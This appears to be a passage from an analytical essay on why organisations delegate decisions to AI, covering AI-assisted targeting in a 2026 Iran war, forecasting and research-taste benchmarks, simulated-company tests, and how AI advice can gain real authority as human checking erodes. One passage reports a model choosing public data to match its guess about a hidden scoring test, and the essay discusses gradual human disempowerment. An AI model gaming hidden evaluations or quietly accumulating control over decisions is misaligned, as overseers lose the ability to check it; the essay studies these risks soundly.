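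A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the military could have divided the checking among many people and started before the war. If each check took 30 minutes, checking 13,000 targets would take 6,500 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days for 38 days. The same 21 people could have checked the first thousand in the three days before the war began. If each check took five hours, the work would need about 210 people, which is still not many for a major war. These checking times are invented, but they suggest that the military was mostly short of reviewers, the same volume problem that the software company had with its code.

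This calculation works only for targets that stay where they are.

| Target | Example | How long the decision can usually wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A naval base, a bridge or a factory | Weeks or longer |
| Movable | A radar that changes position every few days | Hours or days |
| Fleeting | A missile launcher about to fire | Minutes |

There is therefore almost no need for a quick decision on a fixed target, but some fixed targets are also fleeting. A leader's house is fixed, but the leader may be there for only an hour, and the first day's strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The published totals don't separate fixed from fleeting targets, so nobody outside the military can say how many of the 13,000 targets needed a quick decision.

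Commanders may reply that surprise makes even fixed targets urgent, because the enemy moves aircraft out of their hangars and hides equipment after the first wave. This is a good reason to hit many targets at once, but not to choose them at the last minute, since the attacker knows when it will attack and can finish checking beforehand. The argument is stronger later in a war, when the enemy has moved things and new targets turn up every day.

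The clearest benefit of speed in the war was in warning aircrews about threats. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 300 km in 20 minutes, so a warning that slow might arrive long after the crew had flown past the danger. The need for speed was real here, but AI met it by delivering information faster, and the pilot still decided where to fly.

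### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials in reporting at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. Later counts are slightly lower, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children.

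The American military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been late (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), and members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by November 26.

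AI's part in the strike therefore remains unsettled. O'Connor writes that several news organisations, citing American officials, have confirmed that the United States was involved and have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

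The history of the site is better established. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. If a target list still treated the building as part of the base, the information was about ten years out of date, and an ordinary check of recent images might have caught the mistake.

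The school was a fixed building, so nothing about it required a quick decision. By contrast, when the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, they had mistaken it for an attacking aircraft. They had no AI and believed they were about to come under attack. If hurry contributed to the strike on the school, it was because the military had planned to hit a great many targets that day.

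Having a human approve each strike wouldn't necessarily have helped, because someone who checks a target against the same outdated record will agree with the machine. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough for real control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A useful check needs an independent source, such as a new image, and enough time to look at it.

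### Did the pace bring success?

Cooper said in March that AI let American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". He later said the campaign had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region.

Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. He told O'Connor that targeting systems help a military generate as many strikes as possible but don't help it judge whether more strikes will win the war. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Arquilla (2026) likewise judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that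 air power failed against Iran even with AI's help.

Cooper's claim and Feldstein's can both be partly true. The strikes probably destroyed much of what they were aimed at, and faster targeting probably protected some American crews. But if Cooper's objective was to stop Iran from threatening the region, the continuing attacks count heavily against his claim. The attacks also undermine the claim that the military had to move this fast to win, since it did so without winning. They don't prove that a slower campaign would have done better, because bombing might have failed to defeat Iran at any speed.

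Part of the trouble is that a commander knows by evening how many targets the aircraft have hit, but may wait months to learn whether the enemy is closer to giving up. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is failing to check the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and an AI that copies existing procedures will make the same mistakes faster. Without checking results, a military also gets no evidence about which decisions it can safely delegate next.

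### How a chosen tempo becomes a necessity

In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for the armed forces to "accelerate like hell", a phrase he took from Elon Musk. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* quotes the speech and warns that states competing to move first will neglect safety. Hegseth was choosing a tempo, and no enemy had yet imposed it on him. But one side's choice can leave everyone with less time:

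1. One military uses AI to find and strike targets within minutes.
2. Its rival can no longer leave a launcher or a headquarters in the open for an hour, so it moves them constantly and fires sooner.
3. The first military now faces more fleeting targets and needs to decide within minutes, which at the start was only a preference.
4. Both sides remove human checks that take longer than that.

By the last step, the need for speed is real, and an officer who says so is right. Asking that officer to slow down alone would not help.

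The first step is the easiest place to stop, because a military that chose its tempo can change it without anyone else's agreement. It could keep the fast process for fleeting targets and require a recent image and an independent check for everything fixed. It would lose little by waiting, because fixed targets such as bridges don't move. It could also use the time that AI saves for checking. If Maven cuts a day's analysis to a few seconds, a reviewer could spend three hours on the result and the strike would still go ahead much sooner than before. Brennan, who thinks the AI was a real advantage in Iran, also wants analysts who know when to question it.

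The rival can break the chain at the second step by making itself harder to hurt. Spare headquarters, decoys and strong shelters all reduce what it loses by waiting. Matching the attacker's speed often wouldn't protect it, because approving its own air strikes faster doesn't defend its bases. Iran didn't match the American pace of targeting, but it was still fighting nine months later, largely by threatening slow tankers in a narrow strait. It suffered terrible losses, so it is hardly a model to follow, but its case shows that a slower side isn't always forced to copy a faster one.

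Attackers set the pace in cyber defence, and defenders can't negotiate a slower one with criminals. Defenders have to reduce the need for fast human decisions themselves, by separating their networks and allowing software to take only a short list of reversible actions on its own. People can then make the remaining decisions. Companies that haven't taken these steps before an attack will have no time to consult anyone during it, as vendors claim.

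## How good is AI judgment in strategy and policy?

When people have time to decide, the case for delegating depends on whether the AI decides better than they do, or whether they believe it does. That belief is already common. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll in which 94% of 500 chief executives thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. This is a low bar, because the AI has to beat only the worst adviser on the board. But Kazakhstan's national wealth fund went further in October 2025 by appointing an AI system, SKAI, as a voting director.

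It may take years to see whether an acquisition or a new law has worked, so researchers have mostly tested AI on related tasks with quicker results, such as forecasting, choosing experiments and running simulated companies.

### Forecasting against the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of estimating the probability of future events. Some of its questions come from templates and ask about data such as share prices. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and more often require judgment about one-off events.

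In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. "Statistically indistinguishable" means the data can't show which is more accurate, so the result doesn't prove the two are equal. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them to newer questions.

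Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, though they normally do better when they discuss and revise them. It also objects that some questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike the ones Good Judgment's clients ask. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer. Its more serious objection is that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was given. Copying a good market produces accurate forecasts, but it wouldn't help a board whose question no market covers.

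The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline. In its tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as AI bots in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It then forms a bot team by combining the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

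| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring result covers 99 questions and has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be the better one. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals led all these tournaments "by a large margin", a claim that no longer fits the 2026 results.

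Choosing the right bots still matters a lot. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, 2026, a bot was leading another competition, the Metaculus Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those systems, but had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans.

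If the best AI only equals the best humans, q_A and q_H are about the same for an organisation that already employs superforecasters, and the judgment term is close to zero. Such an organisation might still switch to AI to save money and time. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a human team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But few organisations employ superforecasters. A company whose sales director makes the forecasts should compare the AI with the sales director, and it may gain a lot from AI that only matches a top forecaster.

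### Forecasts for making decisions

Most forecasting tests measure how well AI predicts events, but a board considering buying a competitor needs to know what would happen if it did. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters, though they had no up-to-date measurement.

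Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that companies that buy a competitor this year will have higher profits next year. Those companies may have bought competitors because they were already doing well. A board considering a purchase needs to know what the purchase itself would change, and nobody can observe the same company both with and without it.

The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, a free version of *Civilization*, to measure this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, so they can check an AI's causal forecasts directly. The game is much simpler than a real economy, so good results would show only that the AI understands the question.

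There is some early evidence that AI can predict the effects of public policies. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a pilot study in which language models very accurately predicted the effects of food policies, such as measures to reduce waste. The study did not compare the models with human experts. If the results of those policies were already public, they may have been in the models' training data, so testing the models on untried policies would be more informative.

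Forecasters have also done badly on AI progress, where past trends have been a poor guide. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, that year, but AI did solve one. One miss is weak evidence, but Alexander describes similar underestimates every year. An AI could therefore forecast next quarter's sales well and still misjudge a plan that depends on how quickly AI changes.

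### Choosing experiments

Deciding which experiment to run next is a useful middle case between forecasting and strategy. As in strategy, there are many options, a limited budget and ambiguous results to learn from. But in AI research a computer can often score the outcome within minutes, so researchers can tell who chose better.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI with human experts on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code every time, so that programming skill did not decide the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

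They measured how much chip time good choices save. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the AI takes 20, the AI is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, so it would take about 17 hours instead of 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its real advantage might be slight or very large. The model refused one of the eight tasks, so its result is based on seven. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

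These results are strong evidence that AI can be the better judge when it has a clear goal and quick feedback. Delegating for better judgment can also add to the pressure to delegate for speed. A laboratory with months to choose its experiments may delegate the choice purely because the AI chooses better. It then finishes sooner, which leaves its rivals less time to respond.

The best models have become much quicker at matching the experts' results, but their ability to surpass those results has improved more slowly. Since December 2025, their efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of time taken, have doubled only about every 15 months.

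The experts were also better at allowing for chance. The strongest of them first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. A board makes the same mistake when it credits an acquisition for one good year, and it has far fewer chances to correct itself because it might buy only a handful of companies in a decade.

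### When nothing gives a score

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that most tests of automated research measure only performance on easily checked tasks. In their own open-ended test, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues call these first results and plan to repeat the test with better models.

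TasteVal is compatible with a gap, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify. When they hid the scoring method from the models on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the best expert's efficiency to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant. The experts knew the scoring method and might also have done worse without it.

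But this experiment does not support the idea that the gap is growing. With the score hidden, the newer model kept 49% of its efficiency and the older one 40%, so efficiency improved between models at about the same rate with and without a visible score. Kapoor and colleagues may still be right about longer projects in which nobody has defined success, because even the hidden-score tasks had a correct scoring method that a clever researcher could guess.

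AI seems to be worse at choosing problems than at choosing how to solve them. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Similarly, a company's AI might plan an excellent entry into the Brazilian market but be unable to tell whether Brazil was the right place to expand.

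Several tests measure how well an AI judges research ideas by whether it agrees with people. Anthropic's TASTE (2026) uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agreed with the preferred answer only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on specific approaches.

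Neither test can show that an AI has better judgment than the experts, because an AI that spotted a neglected but excellent idea would lose points for it. A board has the same problem if it tests an AI by checking how often it agrees with the directors. If they agree, the AI adds little, and if they disagree, the board has to wait for results to learn who is right. It may need [results from many decisions](#).

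### Running a simulated company

Simulations can test a strategy in a few hours, without years of waiting for results. In the best-known test, from February to July 2024, Cambridge researchers had people and OpenAI's GPT-4o run a car company in a game based on real data about prices, sales and events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the 344 participants included students and executives. One of the researchers had founded the firm that designed the game.

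heise online's *AI as boss* reports that GPT-4o did better than the human players on almost every measure in a game that simulated running a car company. It designed appealing cars at low cost and responded well to market signals. After a simulated pandemic hit, however, the game's virtual board fired GPT-4o sooner than any of the students. The best students had expanded their companies more carefully and kept room to adapt. Top executives also lasted longer than GPT-4o, according to TechSpot.

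The failure would have been hard to predict from GPT-4o's record. A company that practised cautious sequencing would have seen good results quarter after quarter and might have given the AI more authority just before the crash. Good results in a calm market are weak evidence of how an AI will perform in a crash, just as the Patriot's success against Scuds was weak evidence of how it would handle anything other than ballistic missiles.

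GPT-4o is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence of how current models perform. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, from March 2026, offers a newer comparison with people, though stronger models have come out since. It tested AI agents and two finance professionals, with more than 8 and 14 years of experience, on managing a company's finances under uncertainty. The professionals did far better. Only one model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, kept its company in business in most runs (80%). It did almost five times as well as a version with over forty times as many parameters.

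Since the larger model did worse, general ability can't explain the result. Unlike most of the AI agents, the two professionals closed the company's books steadily throughout the game, about 120 times in all, which kept them informed about its real financial position. Two people are a tiny sample, but their habit is easy to teach, so a better procedure might narrow the gap without a better model.

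Two other tests from 2026 put agents in charge of a company for 500 simulated days. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a startup with 34 software tools and a database of 19 tables, and has to revise its strategy as conditions change. In *CEO Arena* (2026), agents built on eight language models compete in the same markets. Its main experiment, which covers 27 markets and 216 company results, also replaces each model in turn with a fixed set of rules, to compare the model with a company that never changes its approach. But beating a fixed rule or another model doesn't show that an agent would beat a good human manager.

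### Why a simulation can mislead

The designers of a simulation have to define success. If success is the cash a company holds after 500 days, an AI can improve its score by cutting research that would have paid off on day 600. The directors of a real company have to decide how much the more distant future matters.

The behavior of simulated rivals also matters. If simulated customers and competitors follow fixed formulas, an AI can learn that a 10% price cut always wins the same number of customers. A real competitor may match the cut, hire away the sales team or complain to a regulator. *CEO Arena* is more realistic because its agents compete with one another. But models trained on similar texts may act more alike than human rivals do, so a strategy that works against them could fail against a founder who would rather lose money than market share.

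In real decisions, people also disagree about the goals. Suppose an AI recommends closing a factory in Leeds and moving production to Poland. In a game, production moves as soon as the player chooses that option, but in a real company the union may strike, the finance director may want to keep both sites, and a major investor may object to the publicity. A plan that looks second-best in the game could therefore be the best one that people will carry out.

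Simulations can also underrate AI because they give every player the same tidy information. In a real company, an AI could read thousands of contracts and emails, more than a chief executive could.

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because the businesses and profits are real. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI mentor over WhatsApp for five months, and the others a standard business guide. The mentor made no difference on average, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained about 15 to 20%, depending on the draft of the paper, while those who had been struggling did about 8 to 10% worse. The struggling entrepreneurs had asked about harder problems. The mentor used GPT-4, so a current model might help both groups more.

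### Deciding what matters

In 2022 the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued, in *Prediction and Judgment*, that AI makes human judgment more important in war. They use "judgment" more narrowly than the term "judgment-driven pressure" does, to mean deciding how much different outcomes are worth. AI, in their account, supplies predictions, which are estimates of what is true or will happen. As prediction gets easier, they argue, the people who decide what to do with it become more valuable. They expected AI to work best with good data and clear goals, which they thought war often lacks.

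In the earlier rule for automatic action in cyber defence, p > C / (C + L), a forecast supplies the probability p, but someone has to decide how bad a needless action (C) and an avoidable loss (L) would be.

Suppose two ministers are deciding whether to close schools because of a new virus, and an AI estimates a 40% chance of a serious outbreak. One minister thinks an outbreak with the schools open would be three times as bad as a needless closure, so she would close them at any probability above 25%. The other thinks the two are equally bad and would close them only above 50%. Both accept the forecast, but they still disagree about what to do. A more accurate forecast of 45% wouldn't help in this case, because neither minister would change their decision.

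The distinction between predicting and valuing therefore still holds, but AI now contributes more to valuing than Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labour implies. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the models almost always built their own tests of success, and Opus 5.0 often chose public data to match its guess about the hidden test. An AI could similarly study a minister's past decisions to predict how they would weigh lost schooling against illness.

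Such a prediction can be right or wrong only if the minister has a settled view. It can't determine which of the two ministers should prevail, since they disagree about values and may know the facts equally well. Parents, teachers and people at high risk from the virus would also have a claim to be heard, even if an AI could predict exactly what each would say.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion that people become more important also depends on people weighing the harms themselves. If the ministers ask only for a recommendation and the AI advises closing the schools, the AI has already given some weight to each harm. The ministers may accept that weighting without noticing it, which is one way [advice can gain authority](#) over a decision that formally remains theirs.

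## How does better advice turn into control of the decision?

If a minister can't tell whether an AI's recommendations on closing schools are right and accepts them every time, the AI determines which schools close, even though she signs the orders and nobody gave the AI any authority. Judgment-driven delegation can therefore happen without a vote or an announcement, and an organisation may not notice that it has delegated anything.

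### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this problem among people long before it arose with AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders can outvote a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and often rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose.

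Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who makes proposals. They must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would do serious harm. The principal investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability E; otherwise she learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. There are then three possible outcomes:

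- If the principal knows the answer, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes.
- If only the agent knows, it proposes its favourite and she accepts.
- If neither knows, they do nothing, because a blind choice might be the harmful one.

Let B be the value to the principal of her best project, and let α be the share of B that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. When α is near 1, their interests almost coincide. If only the agent knows the projects' payoffs, the principal gets αB on average by accepting its proposal and nothing by rejecting it, so she should accept whenever α is above zero.

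Now suppose the agent is the company board's AI. The directors work out the best acquisition for themselves 5% of the time (E = 0.05), and the AI does so 90% of the time (e = 0.90). The AI's proposal decides the matter whenever it knows and they don't:

(1 − E) × e = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

So the AI's proposal determines the outcome in 85.5% of cases, and the directors' own knowledge does in 5%. In the other 9.5% nobody knows, and the company buys nothing. The directors sign every decision, and the minutes would look the same if the directors had worked out each one themselves.

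The AI's interests can differ from the board's in this sense even if it doesn't want anything. If its developers trained it to raise next year's profits, it will favour different acquisitions from directors who care about the next ten years.

The rule that any α above zero is enough assumes that the agent's preferred project never harms the principal. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the plausible projects would lose her money, she can refuse to sign until the agent gives her information showing that he isn't proposing that one. This works only if she can verify the information. The model also treats knowledge as all or nothing, whereas a director who has met the target's founder may have a good reason to object without a full analysis.

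### What happens as the AI improves

The principal also chooses how hard to investigate. If she learns the answer herself she gets B, and if she relies on the agent she gets αeB on average, so each increase in E is worth (1 − αe)B times that increase. She should investigate until this equals the cost of learning a little more, g′(E):

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

As the AI improves, e rises and the left side shrinks, so the directors investigate less. Even diligent directors might do this, because their own analysis would now change the decision less often.

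The table below uses an invented cost of investigation, 1.9BE², which gives the 5% in the example when α is 0.9.

| Situation | Directors know the answer | AI's proposal decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI (e = 0.50, α = 0.9) | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| Original example (e = 0.90, α = 0.9) | 5.0% | 85.5% |
| Stronger AI (e = 0.99, α = 0.9) | 2.9% | 96.2% |
| Stronger AI, and investigating costs twice as much | 1.4% | 97.6% |
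| Original AI, but interests further apart (α = 0.5) | 14.5% | 77.0% |

The fourth row represents loss of practice. Directors who rarely analyse an acquisition themselves take longer when they do, so they have even less reason to try.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who interferes less with a human agent also gets more initiative, because an employee who expects the boss to overrule every proposal puts less effort into the next one. Being overruled doesn't reduce an AI's effort, so a board that leaves its AI alone saves time but shouldn't expect better proposals as a result.

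### What happens if interests diverge

In the last row, the AI's preferred option is worth only half as much to the directors as their own. They respond by learning the answer nearly three times as often, but the AI's proposals still decide 77% of cases. The directors' expected result, before subtracting the cost of investigating, falls from 0.82B to 0.53B.

This assumes that they notice the change. If they still believe α is 0.9, they keep investigating as little as before, and the result is 0.48B. To discover the problem, they need to compare their choice with the AI's in cases where both know the answer. Such cases make up 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%, of decisions. A board that makes five such decisions in a decade would get one comparison about every 44 years, unless it checked more often than is optimal in the model.

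### From useful advice to routine approval

In a real organisation, the shift could happen in these steps:

1. The AI's advice proves useful.
2. Managers start asking anyone who overrules it for a justification.
3. When a decision goes wrong, the person who overruled the AI gets the blame.
4. Staff who could have checked the advice leave or lose their skill.
5. Approval becomes routine.

Some executives already say they would defer to AI. In a 2025 survey of 300 senior executives at large American companies, 44% said they would override a decision they had already planned if an AI advised it, and 38% said they would trust AI to decide for them. The software company SAP sponsored that survey, and the AI company Dataiku sponsored the poll of 500 chief executives about AI and board directors. Both companies sell products that benefit from executives' confidence in AI.

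What executives say they would do is also weak evidence of what they do. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) count a decision as delegated only when someone acts on an AI's answer with little checking, comparison or thought of their own. They conclude that nobody yet knows how common such delegation is, because most studies measure intentions or self-reported use. In the experiments they review, people sometimes follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, but they may also abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

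In an experiment that closely matches the model, Dell'Acqua (2022, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*) gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, as the model predicts. They also judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the weaker AI, which suggests that they cut back too far, at least from an employer's point of view.

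Having to give a reason for overruling advice doesn't always make people follow it. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a statistical risk score when setting bail, and to give a reason if they departed from the recommended default. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed their practice considerably at first but later drifted back towards their old habits. A reason could be as short as "flight risk", so overruling the score took little effort. A manager who has to justify overruling advice before a committee may give in sooner.

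Some evidence about blame comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a patient had been harmed. When an AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment got no comparable protection. A cautious doctor might conclude that agreeing with the AI is usually safer. But the cases were hypothetical, and a company may not treat its managers the way a jury treats a doctor.

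Skill loss has the most direct evidence, from the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier. Before Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. After several months of using AI for some patients, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

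An organisation can also weaken its checkers through a staffing decision, even if none of them loses skills they already had. The US Army did this when it cut back the training of its Patriot crews.

By the last step, approving has become a habit. A heavy workload can have the same effect, as it did on the software company's reviewers. So can hurry, as may happen when officers approve long lists of targets. Aghion and Tirole add that an approver can start too late. Company directors and outside thesis examiners usually have to accept what they are given if they begin work only when the documents arrive. A board with three months to decide can make the same mistake if it waits ten weeks for the AI's report before looking at the target company.

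This evidence comes from recruiters, judges, doctors and soldiers, with each group studied at a different step. The findings make the sequence plausible, but they don't show how often an organisation goes through all of it.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A 2026 experiment suggests that people can resist good advice for quite a long time. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people bargain in groups of three. Players held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and took turns offering trades, such as seven red chips for three green. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI:

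- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could also decline the AI's help on any turn. In simulations, all-AI groups achieved 59.5% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier study.

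Players most often said they would choose the adviser in future (44%), followed by no help (21%), the delegate (19%) and the coach (15%). But the adviser hardly improved the groups' results. Compared with the earlier human groups, the gain rose by 0.6 percentage points with the adviser, 2.6 with the coach and 8.4 with the delegate. Even the delegate's result is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant after the standard correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10).

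The adviser helped so little partly because players asked for its help with only about 55% of their offers. When they asked, they submitted its offer unchanged 71% of the time, so the AI alone determined roughly 39% of offers. Many who changed its offer made it smaller. The coach had even less influence, since only about 30% of players changed their offer after hearing from it. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players with a coach kept their first answer 96% of the time.

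This counts against the idea that good advice quickly turns into control of the decision. In the model, the principal accepts proposals because she knows she is uninformed and the agent is reliable. But these players had their own ideas about fair trades, and the instructions deliberately omitted how good the AI was. Players also had 60 seconds per turn, and waiting for the AI's advice took more than ten of them, which probably discouraged them from asking.

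Company staff would see the AI's record over months, while the players saw it over three short games, and staff might have to explain to a manager why they ignored its advice. But the players risked only a small bonus. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone who delegates a high-stakes negotiation may have to answer for mistakes that nobody checked, which is a sensible reason to keep control.

The experiment also shows why an organisation might come to resent its own approval step. If a manager saw that the delegate produced better results than the adviser because people edited good offers, removing the edits would look like an easy improvement. But the edits may have served a purpose that the score didn't measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a one-for-one chip swap can signal trustworthiness, which matters more between colleagues who will bargain again than between strangers who won't.

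### Investors and voters

Competition can push an organisation through these steps even if its own staff would rather stop. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, including decision-making, these institutions have less reason to consider what people want. Organisations that keep humans involved even when that is slower or more expensive tend to lose ground to those that don't. On this view, humans could gradually lose most of their influence without any AI trying to seize power.

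Suppose one city uses AI to plan its bus routes and average waits fall from twelve minutes to eight. Voters in a neighboring city will ask their mayor why they still wait twelve minutes. The mayor can adopt the same system and keep the right to approve every timetable, but each change the planners make to the system's proposals risks lengthening waits. Investors can put similar pressure on a company whose rivals follow better advice.

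Unlike bus waits, however, the quality of strategy isn't easy to compare. In the earlier acquisition example, the AI's decisions had a quality of 0.70 and the directors' 0.60. If the directors use their own judgment instead of the AI's in one case out of five, the average falls to 0.68. No investor could detect that difference from the handful of companies a board buys in a decade. So competition can't very precisely punish such a board for overruling good advice or reward it for catching bad advice.

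Investors may instead reward a company for appearing to use AI well. In the Dataiku poll, 74% of chief executives said they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to deliver measurable gains from AI. This is again a vendor's survey, but if it is even roughly right, chief executives can face pressure to use AI before anyone knows whether its advice is good.

Comparing rivals' results also fails to reveal bad advice when the rivals share an adviser. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn of a "monoculture of advice", where many people make correlated decisions because they consult similar systems. If five competing retailers all follow the same mistaken forecast and open too many shops, none does worse than the others, so an investor who only compares them will see nothing wrong. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that different models, different questions or distrust of AI can keep decisions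 varied.

### Why the shift may be slow

Many organisations take years to change how they make decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades because institutions and laws adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital may need to change its contracts, insurance and training before it can rely on even a highly accurate new system. Kentucky's judges went back to their old habits even though the law required them to consult the risk score.

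Law and politics also give people reasons to keep a human visibly responsible for decisions. Voters want to know whom to blame when a school closes, and opponents could easily attack a politician who said that software made all the decisions. Plaintiffs need someone to sue, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and warns about automation bias.

These are good reasons to expect people to keep formal authority. They protect real authority less well, because a minister can satisfy the voters, the court and her opponents by signing an order she cannot check. Visible responsibility helps only if it leads her to check more carefully, as it may when she expects close questioning about her reasons. Slow adoption helps more because it gives an organisation time to find out where the advice fails, provided it keeps people who can recognise the failures.

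### Albania's AI minister

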